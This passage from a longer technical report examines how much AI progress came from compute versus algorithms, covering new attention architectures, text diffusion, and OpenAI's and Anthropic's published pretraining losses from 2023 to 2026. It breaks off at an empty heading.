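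The reason is that a filter throws away useful text along with the junk. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, so it gains from the filter. A large one can learn to tell the two apart, and once it has gone through the filtered text many times, it benefits more from new text than from cleaner text. Mohri and colleagues tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens and predict from the results that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, dropping the filter would start to help at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about a thousand times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so filtering should still help today's largest models, though less than it helps small ones. As far as filtering goes, the 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for frontier models. The experiments leave out synthetic text and text that companies pay experts to write, which could matter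 more than filtering in leading models.

### How fast methods are improving

Several well-known estimates appear to agree that methods make AI a few times more efficient each year. Byrnes lists three: the eight-month halving time, a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year, and a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality. He argues that the agreement is a coincidence. The fall in compute for running models mostly reflects distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one, so small models improve whenever large ones do.

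Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60% of the time, then buys many more, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but an outsider comparing the company before and after would see only more compute at the same efficiency. That growth in compute already includes the engineers' gain, so adding the gain separately counts it twice. Published figures support the idea that much of this work only prevents losses. In large training runs, one system achieved 30% of its chips' peak speed in 2019, Google's PaLM achieved 46% in 2022, and Llama 3.1 achieved about 40% in 2024.

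Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, not counting the transformer or better data, come to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. As a check he uses nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from software written for particular chips and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, and he describes himself as far from an expert on the subject. Critics pointed out that he relied on the few innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 use dozens of others. They also pointed out that innovations that only help large models would hardly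 show up in small experiments.

Epoch AI's review gives a much higher estimate. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is that efficiency grows by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The estimates collected in the review range from 1.1 to 300, and some of the methods behind them can go badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would imply efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

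This guess implies that efficiency improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Ho finds hard to explain because the two designs are not different enough. Scale-dependent gains and better data could each explain part of the improvement. Ho thinks data better explains the most recent progress, because models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute. Distillation also inflates the efficiency estimates, since the compute figure for a small model usually leaves out the larger model that produced its training text.

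### Why there is no single share

Even perfect measurements would not give a single answer for how much progress came from compute, because the gain from new methods depends on the scale of training. If a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP to a modern transformer trained with 10²³, compute grows 100,000-fold. By Forethought's figures, the new methods are worth another factor of 21,400 at the larger scale, for a combined gain of about 2 billion-fold.

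If the developer adopts the new methods before increasing compute, the methods contribute a factor of 155, which is 23% of the combined gain on a log scale, and compute gets credit for the other 77%. If the developer increases compute first, the methods contribute a factor of 21,400, or 46%, and compute gets 54%. The final model is the same either way. The Shapley method that Ho and colleagues used would average the two results, giving 35% to methods and 65% to compute. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't establish what caused the improvement.

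In an extreme case, there is no sensible way to divide progress between compute and algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a model in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so a developer short of compute gains nothing from further ideas. The shares also depend on how progress is measured. In the studies above, the split differed between loss, exam scores and the cost of a fixed ability, and between large and small models on the same exam.

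Still, compute was very likely the largest single source of improvement in frontier models up to early 2025. It grew far more than measured efficiency in both sets of historical data, by a factor of a million against 22,000 in one and about 5,000 against 7.5 in the other. Ho's more recent guess that efficiency grows 10 times a year would bring compute's share down to 41% if compute grows fivefold a year, but that guess includes data and post-training as well as algorithms. There is also little support for the idea that compute accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The best models of 2023 would have been much worse as LSTMs, and the best small models of 2025 depended on data that nobody had in 2019.

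The studies also suggest that the transformer was the one change to network design that mattered a great deal, and that later changes mattered fairly little up to 2023. This fits poorly with both the view that design never matters and the view that recent progress came from regular architectural breakthroughs.

### The reinforcement learning years

All four studies cover little of what has happened since developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Ho and colleagues' data and Gundlach and colleagues' account both end in 2023. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while reasoning. When they included these models, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. Patel and Han used recipes from as late as 2025 but tested only pretraining.

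The main obstacle is that companies publish very little about how much compute they spend after pretraining. Epoch AI found no reliable estimate of how fast post-training methods are improving. The closest was an Anthropic safety policy's estimate of a threefold improvement per year, which the company called informal and did not explain.

Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend strongly on scale. Training can only reward a model for solving a problem if the model sometimes solves it, and a small model may never do so. If that is right, reinforcement learning would have worked poorly on the models of 2019 and very well a few years later, and its benefits would be as hard to divide between compute and algorithms as the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's gain at different amounts of compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.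 That experiment would be harder because the result would also depend on the earlier pretraining and data.

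## What new architectures have added since the transformer

In the MIT experiments, changes to the transformer's parts up to 2023 brought only small gains. Developers have since redesigned both steps of its layers, attention and the feed-forward network. In some of the newest open models, most layers no longer use ordinary attention, and fewer than one parameter in twenty is active for a given token. Several teams have also trained old and new designs side by side on the same data, which allows a fairer test of the claim that architecture has stopped mattering.

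### Mixture-of-experts

Most of a transformer's parameters belong to the step that transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts network splits this step among parallel sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token through the few experts it scores highest for that token.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the largest Llama 3 model. Only 49 billion are active at a time, so processing each token takes about 98 billion operations, compared with 810 billion for the Llama 3 model. The design saves computation but not memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, its model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

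While developing K2, K3's predecessor, Moonshot's researchers found that adding experts kept lowering the loss even when compute stayed fixed (*Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025), so developers have moved to more experts. DeepSeek-V3 used 8 of its 256 experts for each token, K2 used 8 of 384, and K3 uses 16 of 896.

### Why long texts are expensive

To process a new token, an attention layer has to compare it with every earlier one and combine information from all of them. In the largest Llama 3 model, this takes about four operations for each of the 16,384 numbers in a vector, for every earlier token and in each of 126 layers. That comes to 8.3 million operations per earlier token. For texts of two lengths, the totals are:

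| Operations | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, for the last token | 83 billion | 8.3 trillion |
| Rest of the network, for the last token | 810 billion | 810 billion |
| Attention, for the whole text | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rest of the network, for the whole text | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The longer text has 100 times as many tokens, and attention compares each one with 100 times as many earlier tokens on average. Attention therefore takes 10,000 times as many operations, while the rest of the network takes 100 times as many. Attention's share of the total rises from 5% to more than 80%.

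Unlike Llama 3, DeepSeek-V4 and K3 can take in a million tokens. Models that reason at length or work as agents produce very long texts, so the amount of computation used for attention matters much more than it did in 2020. Memory is also a problem, because the model has to store numbers for every earlier token in a cache.

### Compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention that reduce computation. In compressed sparse attention, the network merges the stored numbers of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer scores the entries, and the network runs the full attention calculation only on the highest-scoring ones. If each entry covered 10 tokens and the indexer selected 1,000 entries, the full calculation on a million-token text would use 1% of the entries. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into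 each entry, leaving few enough for the layer to attend to all of them. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, although it has more active parameters. Part of the saving comes from storing numbers with fewer bits. Total computation still grows with the square of the length, because the indexer has to score every entry, but it is much smaller than before. These figures don't measure any loss of quality.

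### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention avoids the growth altogether. Each token produces a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which holds the information to store. An ordinary attention layer keeps every key and value. A linear layer instead adds them into a table of fixed size, S:

S ← S + k vᵀ

The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by a query, q, which gives the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches q. This takes the same amount of work at token ten as at token one million. However, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that with keys of 128 numbers, some keys have to overlap once the text is longer than 128 tokens, so the layer can no longer retrieve one token's value without mixing in others.

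Later designs are better at removing or replacing old information in the table. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, belongs to the same family and lets old information fade. DeltaNet first looks up the value the table already returns for a key, then writes only the difference between that value and the new one. Kimi Delta Attention, the linear layer in K3, combines this correction with a separate rate of forgetting for each row of the table.

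Even so, a fixed-size table cannot hold everything in a long text, so developers mix linear layers with full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H are hybrids of this kind. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers are linear. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in seven hybrids from 2026, the median share of full-attention layers was one in four. SGLang, a project that develops software for running LLMs, calculates that K3's cache grows by 27 gigabytes per million tokens, compared with 105 if all its layers used full attention.

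Developers can also combine the two methods. In November 2026, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's linear layers but replaces its 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each of those layers attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions at a time, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

### Old and new designs side by side

Moonshot tested its linear layers on a smaller scale before building K3. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid and a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute for AI, which had no product to promote, ran a similar test with 7-billion-parameter models and about 6 trillion tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the institute's hybrid with its existing transformer, Olmo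 3.

| Test, after pretraining | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Kimi, mathematics (MATH) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Kimi, average of long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| Olmo, MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| Olmo, mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Olmo, code | 19.6 | 17.1 |

The Olmo hybrid matched the loss of the transformer, Olmo 3, with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2 times, respectively. Frontier compute grows about fivefold a year, so the gains equal three to five months of that growth. The comparison slightly favors the hybrid, because three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. The test therefore shows that linear layers beat windowed ones, but it is weaker evidence about how they compare with full attention.

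A hybrid's performance also depends on the type of linear layer and on the ratio of linear to full-attention layers. In Moonshot's test, a hybrid with an older type, Gated DeltaNet, averaged 51.2 on long texts, below the transformer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Moonshot's linear layer lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that in smaller models with equal compute, three linear layers for each full-attention layer lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with full attention alone, while fifteen to one raised it.

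Merrill and colleagues also trained models of up to a billion parameters to see whether the hybrid's advantage grows with scale. They could not distinguish its scaling exponents from the transformer's. The clear difference was in a constant, which suggests that hybrids need modestly less data. They project that the data savings factor rises from 1.3 at a billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion, a size well beyond those used for the fit. Even the higher figure is far smaller than the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which the MIT team put in the hundreds at 2023 compute.

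Moonshot claims a larger gain for K3 as a whole, about 2.5 times K2's scaling efficiency (Kimi, 2026), but that figure includes better data and training methods. So new architectures still make training more efficient, but now by tens of per cent or a factor of two. The savings are larger when a model runs on long texts. This also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model must produce many long attempts.

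### A task that transformers find hard

Hybrids can also do some tasks in one pass that transformers probably cannot, such as tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through any number of swaps. Merrill and colleagues prove that a suitable linear layer can do this, because it can update its table after each swap.

They then trained small models on three kinds of task. The transformer looked up stored items almost perfectly but failed at tracking long series of changes. A purely linear network tracked the changes but had trouble looking items up, finding the right one only about two-thirds of the time on the longest lists. Only the hybrid did well on tasks that combined both skills.

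This ability depends on a small mathematical adjustment that lets a linear layer reverse part of its table as well as shrink it. Without the adjustment, the hybrid's accuracy at tracking long series of changes fell to 36%. Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not include it, so the theorem does not explain why those models do well.

### Designs that failed at larger scale

In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten designs over a wide range of sizes. The best design varied with size, but the ordinary transformer scaled most reliably. Developers have therefore been wary of results from small models.

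MiniMax, a Chinese company, had a similar experience with a hybrid. Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining of its M2 model, describes it in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. MiniMax's small hybrids matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but could not be sure the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model. For M2, MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer.

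The team also tried limiting some layers to a window of recent tokens. At 32,000 tokens, this version and the one with full attention both scored 99 on two tests of finding information in a text. But at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 on one task and the windowed version scored 72, as Raschka reports in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

Small tests can also mislead when they evaluate components separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) finds that the linear layer that works best alone is not always the best one in a hybrid.

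K3 shows that linear layers can work in a large model, although they failed for MiniMax. It is nearly 60 times the size of Kimi Linear and has the same proportion of linear layers. Its linear layers differ from MiniMax's, which may be why it succeeded, but nobody has tested this by training both kinds at that size. MiniMax has meanwhile returned to attention that needs less compute. Its M3 model uses a sparse design, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

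### Text diffusion

Text-diffusion models depart further from the usual method. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, usually beginning with those it can predict most confidently, rather than writing from left to right as autoregressive models do. Open text-diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of similar accuracy.

An often-quoted study found that diffusion language models need 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* by training about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. They first measured a gap of 17.8 times, using the usual score, which assumes that a diffusion model fills in blanks in random order. It never does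 so in practice, and scoring it in the order it actually uses reduced the gap to 12.8 times.

Most large diffusion models now generate text in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. This method and a more efficient network reduced the gap to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. But a model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive, which means much of the improvement comes from giving up what makes diffusion different. The full-text version's loss does fall slightly faster with compute, but if the fitted curves continued, it would not catch up before roughly 10³⁶ FLOP, about a billion times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

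The case for diffusion is stronger when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that when models train on the same limited text many times, autoregressive models stop improving sooner and diffusion models eventually overtake them. This could become important if developers run out of new text.

As of late 2026, no published results showed a text-diffusion model or a model without any attention coming near the frontier. The leading American companies do not publish their designs, so an exception is possible. K3 is the strongest known model in which most layers use something other than ordinary attention. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 was second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work when it was released in July 2026. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the best American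 models overall.

### Finding new designs with little compute

A laboratory with few chips can still contribute to progress if useful designs take little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All the models in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

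Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. This leaves out failed ideas and later tests at larger scale, which can take far more compute. Training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 6,000 times as much as the transformer paper. Wang and colleagues' comparison took 136,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, or almost two years on eight chips. MiniMax's experience shows the risk of skipping such tests. So a small team can invent a good design, but it usually takes a large team to establish that the design works at the frontier.

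The compute used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding ideas that needed almost no computation. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek is the best real test of invention with limited compute, because US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. By Barnett's count, it developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, though companies tend to cite their own work. Moonshot has since adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. By the usual rule, pretraining V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek judged that the model trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months. A shortage of chips evidently does not prevent invention, and may encourage designs that save compute. But DeepSeek still had about 240,000 times the compute used for the transformer paper, so its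 record is weak evidence of what a very small laboratory could do.

The MIT results suggest that new algorithms would help much less if compute stopped growing, since most of the past gain appeared only as training runs grew. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that this dependence on scale matters less for the yearly gains that AI companies report, because they probably compare each model with the previous one rather than with an LSTM.

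He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of larger scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Compute grew only threefold between the 2025 and 2026 models, so the larger scale could have inflated the first figure only slightly.

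The reasoning is sound, but the size of the correction depends on data that only the companies have, which Davidson asks them to publish. His calculation also takes the new methods as given. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have to find those methods with a fixed number of chips.

### Refinements of one approach

These are real changes of architecture in the narrow sense, because attention was the transformer's defining component and K3 uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. But the new designs are close enough to the transformer that engineers can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers and training it further, as in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026).

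DeepSeek-V4 and K3 still learn mainly by predicting tokens and write one token after another. Text diffusion models write in a different order, but they still learn to predict missing tokens. LeCun is asking for models that predict abstract representations instead, as his JEPA does, so success with these designs would not vindicate him.

Linear layers come closer to the learning after training that Sutskever and Patel find missing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the DeltaNet update is a step of gradient descent, the same kind of adjustment that trains a network's parameters. In that sense, most of K3's layers learn as they process their input. But they store what they learn in a table that takes up about 54 megabytes per chip for each request, and an unrelated conversation starts with an empty table.

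## Whether scaling stalled: pretraining loss and reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2026

While developers were redesigning attention, many observers concluded that making language models larger had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of several generations of their models, and these figures allow a partial check of that conclusion.

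### The reports of a wall

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic that week, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that "there is no wall".

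OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, its standard model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and GPT-4o 9%. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 87%, so critics could now cite a small model that had outscored a very large one. Many users noticed only slight improvements in conversation, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July.

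According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the people who built GPT-4.5 judged it mainly by its loss on internal data, such as OpenAI's own code, that they had kept out of the training text. They had come to distrust public tests because the questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data.

### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published measurements of this kind for 13 base models, as part of an argument for common limits on AI development. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss then hardly changed for a long time. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. The exception was GPT-4.5, at about 0.876 according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply to Pachocki.

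In 2026 the loss fell steeply, to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that Pachocki links fluent conversation to GPT-3.5's loss, useful step-by-step reasoning to GPT-4's, and advanced mathematics and cybersecurity to a loss below 0.8. Pachocki drew these links after the fact, so they don't test whether loss predicts ability.

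People who said in 2024 that pretraining had slowed were therefore right about OpenAI, although pretraining could still go further.

### Why the loss stayed flat

Larger training runs might have stopped helping, or OpenAI might not have completed a successful one. GPT-4.5 is the best test because it was the only much larger model of the period. Andrej Karpathy wrote on the day of its release that each half step in OpenAI's version numbers stood for roughly ten times more pretraining compute. GPT-4.5's loss was 3.7% lower than GPT-4's, while the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a fall of about 2 to 3% for a tenfold increase at the scales worked out earlier. The comparison is loose because DeepMind fitted the formula to different text and OpenAI's methods had improved since GPT-4. Still, GPT-4.5 did roughly as well as the scaling laws predict. The expected gain from ten times more compute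 is small, and customers noticed this when they had to pay 30 times the price.

OpenAI also put much of its effort into cheaper models. At launch, GPT-4o cost developers a sixth as much per input token as GPT-4 had, with about the same loss. Prices reflect more than compute, but a company that reaches the same loss with a much cheaper model has probably improved its methods in a way that a chart of loss by date doesn't show.

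Anthropic's data are further evidence against a general stall in scaling. Its loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluation group whose staff had analysed OpenAI's figures, compared the two companies' data. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. If scaling itself had stopped working, both companies should have had trouble.

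However, Anthropic may have started the period with weaker base models and still been catching up to the level where OpenAI had stalled. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so the shapes of the curves can be compared but not their levels.

### Reinforcement learning at the same loss

OpenAI's products improved a great deal while the loss of its base models stood still. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki puts some of the models side by side, using a capability index called AECI, on which higher is better. These are the figures that oaoage gives:

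| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning. Their losses are so close to GPT-4o's that they probably started from the same base model as GPT-4o or a close relative. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22, while GPT-4.5, which has a much better base model, gained 10.

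Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode.

Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of RL, so it could not have shown these gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of the gap may come from tool use. OpenAI trained o3 to decide when to use tools, and credits the model's higher test scores to reasoning and tool access together.

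In an Epoch AI analysis, Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, and Arden Berg estimated that moving to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That is a large gain for one change, but its size depends on the test. Reasoning helps most on problems with several steps and a definite answer, which make up many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 would look stronger on a test of obscure facts.

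The same change seems to have sped up progress in general. Epoch AI finds that scores on its capability index began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to RL. But within a few months, the companies used more RL, had their models write out reasoning, and used more compute on each answer, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much each change contributed.

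WeirdML V2, one of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. If so, RL made models better mainly at the kinds of work it trained them for, which is close to Sutskever's complaint about generalisation.

An observation by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, strengthens the case for RL as the cause. The 2024 speed-up was mainly at OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate didn't change that year, but it doubled in much the same way in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that helped its researchers, but nobody had offered that explanation for OpenAI's a year earlier, when the agents were too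 weak. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic later. Two companies are a small sample, and nostalgebraist describes the data as sparse and noisy, but one cause that reached the companies at different times is a simpler explanation than two separate causes.

### How the gains grow with compute

RL and longer reasoning both use compute, so supporters of the compute view can count them as further kinds of scaling. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts in which the model's AIME score rose steadily with each multiplication of either its RL training compute or its test-time compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering. Noam Brown and two colleagues who worked on o1 discussed the effect of test-time compute in an interview with Sequoia Capital, whose summary describes the discovery of "strong test-time compute scaling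 laws".

Returns diminish here as well. o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Sixty-four times as much computation therefore removed about a third of the errors. Extra attempts help much more when a program can check the answers. A model with a 5% chance of success on each of 64 independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), and the checker can pick out the attempt that worked. This favours mathematics and programming over work that a program cannot check.

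OpenAI reported in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much RL training compute for o3 as for o1, and that performance was still rising. Later that year, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published experiments that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. The share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve as RL compute grew, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Some choices in the training recipe changed the level at which the curve flattened, while others only changed how soon the model reached it. Curves fitted to the early part of a 100,000-chip-hour run also predicted its later course, much as the pretraining formulas predict the loss of a larger model.

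A curve for a fixed set of problems has to flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. With common RL methods, a model also learns nothing more from a problem it always solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. To sustain the gains, developers must keep finding harder problems with reliable rewards, which they cannot get from more compute alone.

The rapid growth in RL compute could also happen only once. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its training compute to RL one year and 50% the next, while its total budget grows fivefold. RL compute then grows 250-fold. If the share stays at half, RL compute can then grow only as fast as the whole budget. So the years in which RL went from a tiny share of training compute to a large one may have pushed capabilities ahead of their long-term trend without permanently raising the rate of progress.

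### The steep fall of 2026

Pretraining loss began to fall faster just as RL was becoming a major expense. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and about eleven months at the second.

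The factor of seven depends on how the trend lines are fitted. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll. A fit with a break can also place the break wherever the contrast is greatest. The starting level matters too. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The first part of the fall in loss therefore only returned OpenAI to the level its most expensive model had reached a year earlier, and most of the improvement beyond that level came later.

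METR found a smaller and less clear acceleration in Anthropic's loss in 2026. Part of the difference is that the loss was already falling in the years before, which left less room for a sharp change in slope.

Oddly, Epoch AI's and METR's indexes of model capability both kept to their earlier trends when OpenAI's loss began to fall sharply. In a note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that a model's performance depends on how well its base model predicts text and how effectively it uses many output tokens, for example to reason at length. The balance between the two has varied over time among OpenAI's models. On this account, better use of output tokens could have raised test scores in 2024 and 2025 while loss stayed flat, and better base models could have contributed more in 2026. Total progress could then look steady even though its source had changed.

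METR published this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports. The hypothesis fits the table above well, since o1 and o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o although their base models predicted text about equally well. If it is right, the drop in loss does not mean AI progress suddenly became seven times faster. But the same mismatch would arise if the loss figures exaggerated the change, so the note does not rule out a fault in the measurement.

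### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 did would then have a loss of 0.958 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be a real improvement of almost 6%, although the chart shows less than 1%. Such an error would make progress before 2026 look flatter than it was and the break look sharper. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again that year.

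The test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, so differences as small as the 0.002 between o1 and o3 are meaningless. A fall of more than 0.1 is too large to be due to chance, especially since every model predicted the same text. But a small sample of one company's code may still be unusual in ways that happen to favour newer models.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One of his objections is that OpenAI tests on code, and recent models train on more of it. If the company greatly increased the share of code in its training text in early 2026, loss on code would fall faster than the model's general ability rose. A fixed sample of code also comes from a particular period, and models with later training data have seen more of that period's libraries and programming habits.

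Ivanov's results suggest that loss on code is usually a fair guide to loss on other text. He calculated the losses of 19 open reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and switching between them hardly changed his finding that models with equal loss still improved about half as fast as the best open ones. But he measured a general relationship across models from several companies, which could hold even if one company had abruptly changed its training text. To answer Ord directly, OpenAI would have to publish the same curve for other kinds of text.

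A company can also change a model's loss without changing how useful the model is. Kaplan raises this as an objection to using loss as a limit, because the way developers arrange training or format the test affects the number. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI manipulated its figures, and it had little reason to before it published them. The objection would become more serious if regulators or rival companies enforced a limit.

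*Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that the fall is an artefact, and the mathematical results are a good reason to agree. A model that starts solving problems that had been open for years has improved at something, whatever its loss on OpenAI's code. But the results don't show how much the base model contributed, because the same systems also had more RL and more time to think.

### What could have caused the fall

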